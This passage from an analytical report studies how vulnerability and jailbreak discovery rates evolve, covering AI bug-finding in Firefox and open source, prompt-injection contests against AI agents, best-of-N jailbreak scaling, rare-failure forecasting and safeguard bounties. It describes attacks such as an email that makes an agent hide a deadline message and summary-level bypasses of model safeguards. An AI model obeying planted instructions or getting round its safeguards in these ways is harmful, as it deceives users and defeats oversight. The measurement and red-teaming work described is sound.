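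Returns fell much faster for individual researchers than for the programs. In the fitted curves, researchers find a tenth bug in one program only about 1.4% as often as they find a first. Total earnings by the tenth bug are about 25 times as high, so the expected payoff, which is the product of the two, is roughly 35% of its starting level. For researchers who spread their work over many programs, the same calculation gives an expected payoff about 55% above the starting level. It therefore makes sense for researchers to move to another program while the current one still has bugs.

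Maillart and colleagues attribute these falling returns to differences in skill and outlook among researchers. Programs with twice as many researchers had slightly more than twice as many finds, which fits this explanation, but programs with many easy bugs probably also attract more researchers.

Departures to newly launched programs also feed into the decline, and they hit younger programs harder than older ones.

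### Is the supply unlimited?

Spring's argument that the supply of vulnerabilities is practically unlimited relies on a theorem about idealized computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has limited memory, so in principle somebody could check every possible state. Spring replies that 3.5 gigabytes of memory, which a cheap phone can provide, has about 10^8,428,839,878 possible states.

However, the number of states is a poor guide to the number of vulnerabilities. A mathematical proof can cover an enormous number of states at once, just as a short proof can cover every even number. Spring accepts that such proofs can rule out particular kinds of error in particular programs, but he doubts that they can cover a whole modern system, including its connections to other software and possible design mistakes. That is a good reason to expect more vulnerabilities in a web browser, but it gives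 no estimate of how many there are or how long the next one will take to find.

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) go further in *Vulnerability Abundance* and build a program with no limit on its number of vulnerabilities. Their "Vulnerability Factory" starts with 11, and each run writes a new piece of software containing five more. They argue that the 11 + 5k vulnerabilities after k runs are all distinct under the rules of the main public catalogue.

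The proof correctly shows that a program that keeps writing faulty code will keep producing vulnerabilities, just as a program that keeps writing misspelled words will never run out of misspellings. It doesn't show that a fixed piece of ordinary software has an endless supply. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos acknowledge that it may still be possible to find and fix every vulnerability in a particular well-made program. They add that attackers use very few of the vulnerabilities that exist. By the end of 2025, the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities had 1,484 entries, out of more than 200,000 published.

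Whether the supply of vulnerabilities is infinite matters little when planning a testing budget. Any budget would run out before testers found all of a finite pool of ten million, and a forecast of 52 reports next year could be right in either case. A useful forecast specifies the period, amount of effort and search method it covers, and the search method changed in 2026.

### A better search method

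Mozilla searched its Firefox browser for vulnerabilities with two of Anthropic's models within a few months. According to the Mozilla post quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, and an early version of the more capable Claude Mythos Preview then found 271. The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security problems in April 2026, up from the previous record of 76 in March.

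Many of these vulnerabilities can't have been new. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* describes one that had been in the browser for 20 years and another for 15. Firefox had not become twelve times less secure in the few months between the totals of 22 and 271. Mozilla didn't publish how much searching went into each total, so the increase can't be attributed to the difference between the models alone.

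There was some doubt about how serious the vulnerabilities were. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reported that Mozilla's official advisory credited Claude with only three catalogue entries, and inferred that many of the 271 were probably minor. But CryptoSlate reports that 180 were rated high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

A better method makes a declining discovery rate rise again because the rate depends on the search as well as on the software. In the earlier example of 100 problems of varied difficulty, 29 were left after two years and testers were finding 0.9 a month. If a new tool then finds each remaining problem ten times as fast, the rate jumps to nearly 9 a month, almost what it was on the first day, although nobody has changed the system. Six months later, only 11 problems remain and the rate has fallen to about 1.1 a month.

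Smaller jumps of this kind happened long before AI. Ozment mentions 22 vulnerabilities that searchers found in graphics libraries between August and October 2004, when they turned to the code that reads image files.

The jump in 2026 affected far more software. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, a program for securing critical software. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that these partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had so far received a critical or high rating. The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number of them, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large. Since the total combines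 many products and leaves out the effort spent finding the vulnerabilities, it can't show how close any one product is to running out of them.

Mythos discovered a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, according to eWeek's *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox*. The bug must date from about 1999, so it was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied and for another twenty years afterward. The decline they measured was real, but it reflected what people could find with the methods of the time.

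Mozilla reached the opposite conclusion to Spring. Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox* quotes Mozilla's Holley as writing that "the defects are finite" and that it is becoming possible to find them all. One large batch of discoveries can't settle this, because the first search with a much better method would find many vulnerabilities whether or not they run out. Later models will provide a better test, because if Holley is right, each should find fewer old vulnerabilities in Firefox than the one before with the same amount of searching.

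AI search also weakens Rescorla's argument for leaving vulnerabilities alone. Ozment listed the use of similar tools as one reason two people find the same vulnerability. If defenders and attackers run similar models over the same code, the chance of rediscovery, p, should rise, making it more valuable to find vulnerabilities first. Nobody connected with Glasswing seems to have published a rediscovery rate, so the size of this effect is unknown.

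### Finding is now easier than fixing

A vulnerability that a model finds remains until somebody fixes it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's project had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 97 of them (6%), though the project was only about two months old and some of the reports must have been recent.

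*After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) argues that fixing vulnerabilities has become the bottleneck. It proposes that developers measure the share of known vulnerabilities they have fixed by the time they release a product. Hardly any developers publish that figure, so the paper uses Verizon data on organizations that install other developers' patches. In 2025 these organizations fully dealt with 26% of the entries on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. The median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43.

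These figures predate Mythos and, as Sistany acknowledges, concern installing patches rather than writing them. But they show how a backlog can grow while people work as fast as ever. In data from the security company Qualys, the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days, but the workload grew by 78%, so teams got to a smaller share of it.

The vulnerabilities that remain unfixed may also be worse than average. Teams tend to do the easy fixes first, and Sistany argues that the harder ones often involve the basic design of a system, where a mistake is especially useful to an attacker. He admits the correlation is loose, since some memory errors are easy to fix and very valuable to attackers. A list of confirmed but unfixed vulnerabilities is also worth stealing, because it saves an attacker the work of finding them.

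AI can speed up fixing too. CyberScoop reports Anthropic's claim that customers used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Sistany cites research systems that produce plausible patches for over 80% of the vulnerabilities in some benchmarks. But those benchmarks use bugs that somebody has already located and can reproduce. Even after a patch is written, someone still has to check that it breaks nothing else, adapt it for older versions and get users to install it.

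A discovery curve counts vulnerabilities as found whether or not anyone has fixed them. Mozilla's full-time team, which knew the code and controlled the releases, fixed all 271 Firefox vulnerabilities, but the open-source maintainers still had 1,499 left to fix.

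## Does an unchanged AI model run out of flaws?

Ozment and Schechter collected seven years of reports on OpenBSD, but AI developers usually replace a model long before anyone could do the same for it. The closest evidence on an unchanged model comes from a three-week public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to attack agents running on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, the success rate per attempt stayed roughly constant until the contest closed.

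### What counted as a success

The competition had 41 scenarios, four of which served as a pilot and don't count toward the success rates. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox and uses it to try to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit that message from its summary. Other scenarios involved agents that write code or operate a computer through its screen.

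An attack normally succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint that anything was wrong. A program checked the action. A language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion, with a pass mark of 7. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven checked only the action and two checked only the reply.

Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, and about 12.8% of these passed. The published success rates are lower, at 3.2% overall, because they are percentages of all attempts, including those not submitted.

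The organizers removed duplicates by comparing the exact text of attacks on the same model in the same scenario. An attack that differed by one letter therefore counted as new, and the same text counted again if it worked on another model or in another scenario.

The rules also favored the attackers, who could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organizers had also asked vendors to turn off their outer filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That bound is reasonable for attackers of similar skill, but better attackers could exceed it.

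### Why the curves were nearly straight

The participants were reporting successful attacks, and more than one attack could exploit the same vulnerability. The study mentions no patches during the contest, so a flaw exploited on the first day was presumably still there on the last. If the participants had been reporting distinct vulnerabilities instead, a straight line would suggest that 271,588 attempts had found only a small part of the pool.

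Suppose a model has exactly one flaw, and 1% of attempts exploit it successfully. The first 10,000 attempts produce about 100 successes, the next 10,000 produce about another 100, and a graph of total successes against attempts stays a straight line however long testing continues. Now suppose a second model has a million flaws, and each attempt has a 1% chance of exploiting one of them at random. Its graph looks the same. After 20,000 attempts, both models have about 200 successes, but testers have found only one flaw in the first model and nearly 200 different flaws in the second.

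The lines could also be straight because opposite trends cancelled out. Participants presumably got better with practice, which would make the lines steeper, and moved from easy scenarios to harder ones, which would make them flatter. A second wave of scenarios also gave participants new targets, even though the models were the same.

Some of the curves bent upward. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's SecAlign 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded more often between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective method and were reusing it. Sharp rises for two other Chinese models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, coincided with the discovery of attacks that worked in many scenarios, so reuse of a few flaws could also explain those rises.

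### A few reusable flaws or a vast supply?

Dziemian and colleagues looked for reuse directly by searching the successful attacks for nearly identical texts that had worked in at least three scenarios. They found five groups of such texts, four of which each came from a single person. The largest group had 63 attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models.

The five groups contain only 117 of the 8,648 attacks. However, the search could miss attacks that exploited the same flaw in different words, and it did not count repetition confined to one or two scenarios. So 117 is a minimum for reuse, and the true figure could be far higher.

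Success was also concentrated among a few people, who could each have relied on a few favorite methods. The 50 most active participants, about 11% of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of successful attacks. But the top 50 also accounted for about 88% of attempts, so if they were largely the same people, the concentration mostly reflects how many attacks they tried.

The organizers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had originally succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, although 25% to 64% of them worked on the more vulnerable models. The simplest explanation is that the 13 models share some flaws, and that the weaker models have additional ones that the strongest lacks. But two attacks that both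 transfer could exploit the same flaw or different ones, so transfer rates don't show how many flaws there are.

A failed transfer is also weak evidence that a flaw is absent, because many of the attacks failed when the organizers repeated them on the same model they had first worked on. Even for the Claude and GPT models, where repeats were fairly reliable, the success rate on a rerun was only somewhere above 50%.

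The results for Claude Opus 4.5 give some reason to think that a strong model has a limited supply of flaws, at least for these attackers. Roughly 60 of about 12,000 attempts succeeded, all in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 37.

### Which data would settle it?

Counting flaws requires deciding when two attacks exploit the same one, and that decision can greatly change the count. To study attackers' strategies, Dziemian and colleagues had a language model describe the methods used in each attack, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. Combining similar descriptions reduced these to nearly 1,000 groups, and further merging left 27.

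*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports the same difficulty with text items such as entries in grading rubrics. When items had to share at least half their words to count as the same kind, nearly every item was the only one of its kind, so Turing's estimate of the chance that the next item would be a new kind stayed near 100%.

Attacks that the same repair stops are more likely to share a flaw than attacks with similar wording. To find them, the developer could train a copy of the model to resist one group of attacks, then replay all the others on that copy. Any that stop working probably share a flaw with the first group, although training can also make a model more resistant in general. The developer would need to replay each attack many times, because many fail on a second try even without the extra training.

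With the attacks sorted into flaws, the next step is to count how many participants found each one. Böhme describes an estimator from ecology, due to Chao, that puts a lower bound on the total number of species:

species found + Q₁²/(2Q₂)

Here, Q₁ would be the number of flaws that exactly one participant found, and Q₂ the number that exactly two found. Suppose the successful attacks exploit 60 distinct flaws, four of them found by one participant and eight by two. The formula adds 16/16, or one more flaw, so the participants have probably found nearly everything their methods can find. If there are instead 2,000 flaws, with 1,200 found by one participant and 300 by two, the formula adds 2,400, and at least 4,400 exist. Counting people instead of attacks prevents one person's 63 rewordings from being counted as 63 discoveries.

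A discovery curve that counted distinct flaws instead of successful attacks would help too. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have the full dataset, so they could plot one.

### The larger competition of 2025

Gray Swan had run a bigger contest a year earlier, sponsored by the UK institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts between March 8 and April 6, 2025. They attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 62,000 times. An AI judge ruled on each submission, and human experts handled appeals. New scenarios appeared every week. Some prizes went to the participants with the most successes, which gave people a reason to reuse attacks that had already worked.

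The published success rates are 27.1% for instructions planted in outside material, 5.7% for attacks that the user typed directly, and 12.7% overall. These are much higher than the 2026 rates, but they are shares of user sessions, and a session could include many attempts. The success rate per attempt was about 3.4%, close to the 3.2% of 2026. Even these two rates are hardly comparable, because the models were different and the later contest also required attackers to hide what they had done.

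Every model in the 2025 contest failed at least once in every scenario. The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks, which became the Agent Red Teaming benchmark that Anthropic later dropped. They replayed these attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attack per scenario, the models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With 10 to 100 attacks, most models failed in nearly all scenarios. Because all of these attacks had worked before, the 10 to 100 figure applies to an attacker who already has a good collection and doesn't measure the effort of finding a new flaw.

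Attacks that beat the more robust models again transferred best to other models, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. The organizers also found one attack text that could be reused by changing only the harmful request in it. It worked in 58%, 50% and 45% of scenarios on three Gemini models, and in 33% on models from Cohere and Meta. This is the best evidence from either contest that a few flaws can account for many successful attacks, though the models could still have thousands of other flaws that attackers didn't need to find.

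### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Testers can record more successful attacks without discovering a new flaw, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five small models, without jailbreaks or rewording. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 random tries, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. The figures rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

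With so many answers, even a very accurate judge can mislead. If it wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, the model will appear to have failed at least once on 63% of the requests it always answered safely. Olmo's low total suggests that the judge made such errors much less often, at least on Olmo's answers. Results also depend heavily on how answers are judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model evaluated the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review.

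### Why the last requests take so long

If each independent attempt at a single request has a chance p of success, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 - p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. But when researchers average over many requests, they often see a much slower decline called a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of requests that have not yet succeeded by the same factor.

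Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true. They analyzed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. Each request followed the exponential rule, but some had a tiny chance of success per attempt. The easy requests fall early and soon stop affecting the average, which then depends on the very hard ones. (The varied-difficulty model for software worked in the same way, with flaws in place of requests.)

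The table compares one request that has a 1% chance of success per attempt with a mixed set that follows a power law with an exponent of 0.3. A request is "unbroken" if no attempt on it has succeeded yet. I set the mixed set's starting level at 80% after ten attempts.

| Attempts per request | One request: chance it is unbroken | Mixed set: share unbroken |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 80% |
| 100 | 37% | 40% |
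| 1,000 | 0.004% | 20% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 10% |

With an exponent of 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the share of requests still unbroken, because 10^(-0.3) is about 0.5. After k attempts, the unbroken requests are mostly those with a chance of success below about 1/k per attempt. Each time this threshold drops to a tenth, about half as many requests lie below it. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the converse also holds, so a power law in the average across requests implies a particular pattern of very hard requests.

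For one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, the unbroken share fell faster than any power law. Attackers broke all 159 requests within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the fall. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common elsewhere partly because people design benchmarks with a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more likely to pursue an interesting pattern.

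The law is useful for extrapolation. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive it directly for the unbroken share. If U(n) is the share unbroken after n attempts per request and α is the exponent, then

U(N) = U(n) × (n/N)^α.

Researchers made 100 attempts on each of 159 requests, using three attack tools, two models and two judges, and used the results to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that assumes any request that failed in the first 100 attempts will never succeed. In one case, the true rate was 75.2%; their method predicted 74.3% and the simpler one 63.4%. One attack tool did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a test with one attempt per request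 can rank attacks in the wrong order.

The fit holds only for the requests, attacker and judge that produced the data, and it can fail completely. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), attacks succeeded on nearly every attempt for some requests and never in 100 attempts for many others. No smooth distribution of difficulty matched that pattern, so the paper includes no forecast beyond 100 attempts.

None of these curves measures the number of flaws. An attacker might break all 159 requests through one flaw that works better on some topics than on others, or through a different flaw for each request. A long tail of unbroken requests means that some are hard to break with the method in use, but a new method could break them immediately.

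### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

A company may receive billions of different requests, though it is unlikely to receive the same one 10,000 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the worst of these requests from a small test in which nothing has gone wrong.

For each test query, the method estimates the probability p that the model would respond harmfully. This can be far below 1% and still be measurable, for example from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a particular harmful answer. The method converts p into a score, -log(-log p), and ranks the queries by it. Near the top of the ranking, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as the score rises. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. With 1,000 test queries, the highest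 score is roughly the score that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the line gives an estimate of the score that one in 100,000 would reach.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with up to 100,000 machine-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. But some errors were very large, and the average in the main test was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

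The forecasts can also help decide how to spend a testing budget. Jones and colleagues asked whether a tester should generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Following the forecasts led to the better option in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. This rose to 79% when the two options differed by a factor of more than 100.

These forecasts assume that the queries in deployment resemble those in the test and that attackers don't adapt. The largest forecast covered a thousandfold increase in queries, far less than the increase from a test of 1,000 to a billion users' requests. Because the line depends on only ten queries, a different sample can move it substantially.

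In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real users' chatbot prompts that had been labeled "toxic". They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low.

They warn that the forecast can fail if the scores stop following a straight line beyond the range of the test, or if the test lacks a rare kind of input that is much more dangerous than the rest. If one prompt in 100 million gets past a model's safeguards, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about 100. No forecast based only on common inputs can succeed when those inputs carry little information about the rare ones.

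A new class of attack, like the one OpenAI found against GPT-5.1, is such a rare input. Testers can use forecasting to estimate how often known kinds of attack will succeed at a larger scale, which is useful to the company with the email agent, but they still have to find the new kinds.

Better measurement can help with known kinds of flaws. Angell and colleagues estimate rare failures by sampling answers from a deliberately less safe copy of the model, then adjusting each answer's weight. An answer that is 100 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original counts for a hundredth as much. This method matched brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers, and its estimates also gave accurate forecasts for queries outside the test. But harmless-looking changes of wording could shift a query's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording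 may be a poor guide to the risk of another.

Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the forecast line. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and reduced the worst-case risk. The training can use rare inputs that the later test will lack, but only if someone already knows about them.

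## Do fixes and new versions make AI systems harder to break?

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can retrain the model or change the filters around it, and new releases usually change both further. One way to tell whether these changes help is to measure the effort a successful attack takes. For the best-protected systems, that effort has risen a great deal since 2024. But the gains are concentrated in a few subjects and companies, and by late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested.

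### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares tests of two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. In both tests, experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. The earlier system took them 10 minutes, because an already public attack worked on it. The later one took them more than seven hours, and they had to develop a new attack. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

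The institute didn't name the systems, which may have come from different developers, so this isn't a before-and-after test of one company's fixes. The comparison also rests on only one search per system. If the two systems were equally hard to break, with the same constant chance of being broken in any minute of testing, the probability that the second search would last at least 42 times as long as the first would be 1/(1 + 42), or 1 in 43. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, unless the institute chose this pair because the contrast was so large.

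Protection also differed greatly by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a researcher at the institute describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others five hours. A company may build a monitor for one subject only, and subjects with few innocent uses are easier to block without annoying customers. UK AISI also found that, even within a protected subject, some systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

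The institute attributes newer models' improved resistance to attack mainly to the effort companies put into their defenses. Greater capability alone doesn't make models robust. When the institute compared models' resistance to attacks from the 2025 Gray Swan competition with their scores on a difficult science test, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

Davies calls hours of work "a pretty rough metric" and says his team's attacks become more sophisticated whenever the defenses improve. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A system that took seven hours to break in 2025 might take less time now, even if nobody has changed it.

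The institute's experts can also have access that outsiders lack. For work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the private reasoning of its safety monitors. An equally skilled outsider without this access would probably need longer to break the same safeguards.

In a later cybersecurity test, according to OpenAI, the institute needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied. Six hours is far longer than the 10 minutes Davies reported for subjects outside biology, but his figure was for a different model. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after this test, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't verify that the final set-up worked.

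### What a standard toolkit costs to run

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures in dollars the effort needed to break a model. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it split known jailbreaks into building blocks and wrote a program to recombine them. It then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under identical conditions. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, such as biology or cyberattacks.

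FAR.AI estimated that an attacker with this toolkit would spend $58 to find a jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject tested, and $24 to find one for cyberattacks alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also broke for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

These costs are for one search method. The toolkit covers a base set of popular techniques, and FAR.AI withheld some attacks. It also assumed a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert help produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. At an assumed fee of $300 an hour, the six expert hours that broke GPT-5.5 would cost $1,800. That isn't directly comparable with the $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which has stronger safeguards than GPT-5.5, but an expert with a new idea could plausibly do better than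 a search through old ones.

FAR.AI says every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that already has defenses, so Grok and Gemini lacked protection that other companies were already using. These gaps also limit what companies with stronger defenses can achieve alone, because an attacker who fails to break Claude can try Grok instead.

### Anthropic's safeguard trials

Anthropic has run a series of trials of its classifiers, the filters that check what goes into a model and what comes out. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first two. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and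 used a lot of computing power, so it might not have been practical to release.

Anthropic then built a lighter version of the classifiers, which increased computation by 23.7%. It raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In an automated test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

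In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system guarded by the new technique, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. It judged another to be borderline, because that jailbreak needed substantial changes for some questions and part of the answer to the last question. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total.

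The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants who made progress with a method could keep using it.

The results don't show that the lighter version was weaker than the prototype. If testers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they will find none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time, so the two systems could have been equally strong.

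Anthropic later opened another bounty for universal jailbreaks of the classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ran one on the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and participants found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. In the model's system card, Anthropic concluded that breaking these safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)."

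### What 1,000 hours without a find can show

Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is

e^(-λT).

If testers make finds at a rate of λ per hour, their chance of finding nothing in T hours falls to 5% when λT is about 3. At any higher rate, they would have had more than a 95% chance of at least one find, so a search of T hours with no finds gives a 95% upper bound of 3/T per hour. For a 1,000-hour search, that is 3 finds per 1,000 hours. If the public then spends 100,000 hours attacking the system (ten hours each from 10,000 people), with the same skill and at the same rate, the bound allows up to 300 finds. The true rate could also be zero, and many of the 300 finds could exploit the same flaw.

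The same calculation works for all three trials. With one find instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

| Trial | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Upper bound per 1,000 hours | Upper bound for 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype bounty | 3,000 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | 1.3 | 130 |
| Bounty before Claude Fable 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 3.0 | 300 |

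The upper limit on the rate of finds is lower for the public challenge, in which someone succeeded, than for the Fable 5 bounty, in which nobody did, simply because the challenge lasted longer. Fable 5's safeguards may be far stronger than those of 2025, but the bounty can't establish that they are. To bring the limit for Fable 5 down to one find per 100,000 hours, Anthropic would need about 300,000 hours of testing without a find.

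The calculation assumes that all attackers are equally skilled, which is probably its weakest part. Suppose one attacker in 1,000 can break a system in an afternoon and the others never will. A trial with 100 participants has a 90% chance of including no skilled attackers, but a group of 10,000 will include about ten. UK AISI's experts needed seven hours to get a kind of result that took the public thousands of hours, though on different systems.

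A constant rate is probably too pessimistic for a product whose developer monitors it. Anthropic can investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger its classifiers, and it can update the classifiers after the first successful attack rather than after all 300.

### Claude Fable 5 after its release

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about a subject such as cybersecurity or biology, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in under 5% of sessions and warned that some flagged requests would be harmless (Poireault, 2026, *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*).

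Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects and claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It said the hacker had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which doesn't disable the separate classifiers. The two sides disagreed partly about the definition of a jailbreak, since Anthropic counts only a bypass of its core safeguards that gives meaningful help with a high-risk activity.

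According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

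Anthropic disputes that the bypass gave attackers anything new. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, although it says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon.

On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

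By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

0DIN, which runs a bounty program for AI flaws, claimed that it had 11 jailbreaks of Fable 5 on file before the one that made headlines. 0DIN has a commercial reason to stress how many jailbreaks exist, and the count doesn't measure how serious they were. The claim is also compatible with Anthropic's June 30 statement that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, because a system can have dozens of narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. For the same reason, the Amazon report didn't contradict the earlier bounty, which had found no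 universal jailbreaks and provided little evidence about narrow ones.

### How a fix differs from a software patch

AI developers rarely have a faulty line of code to patch, so they train the model or a filter on examples of what to block. The trained model or filter may recognize related attacks, including some that nobody has tried yet. It may also miss variants of the original attack or block legitimate requests that resemble it.

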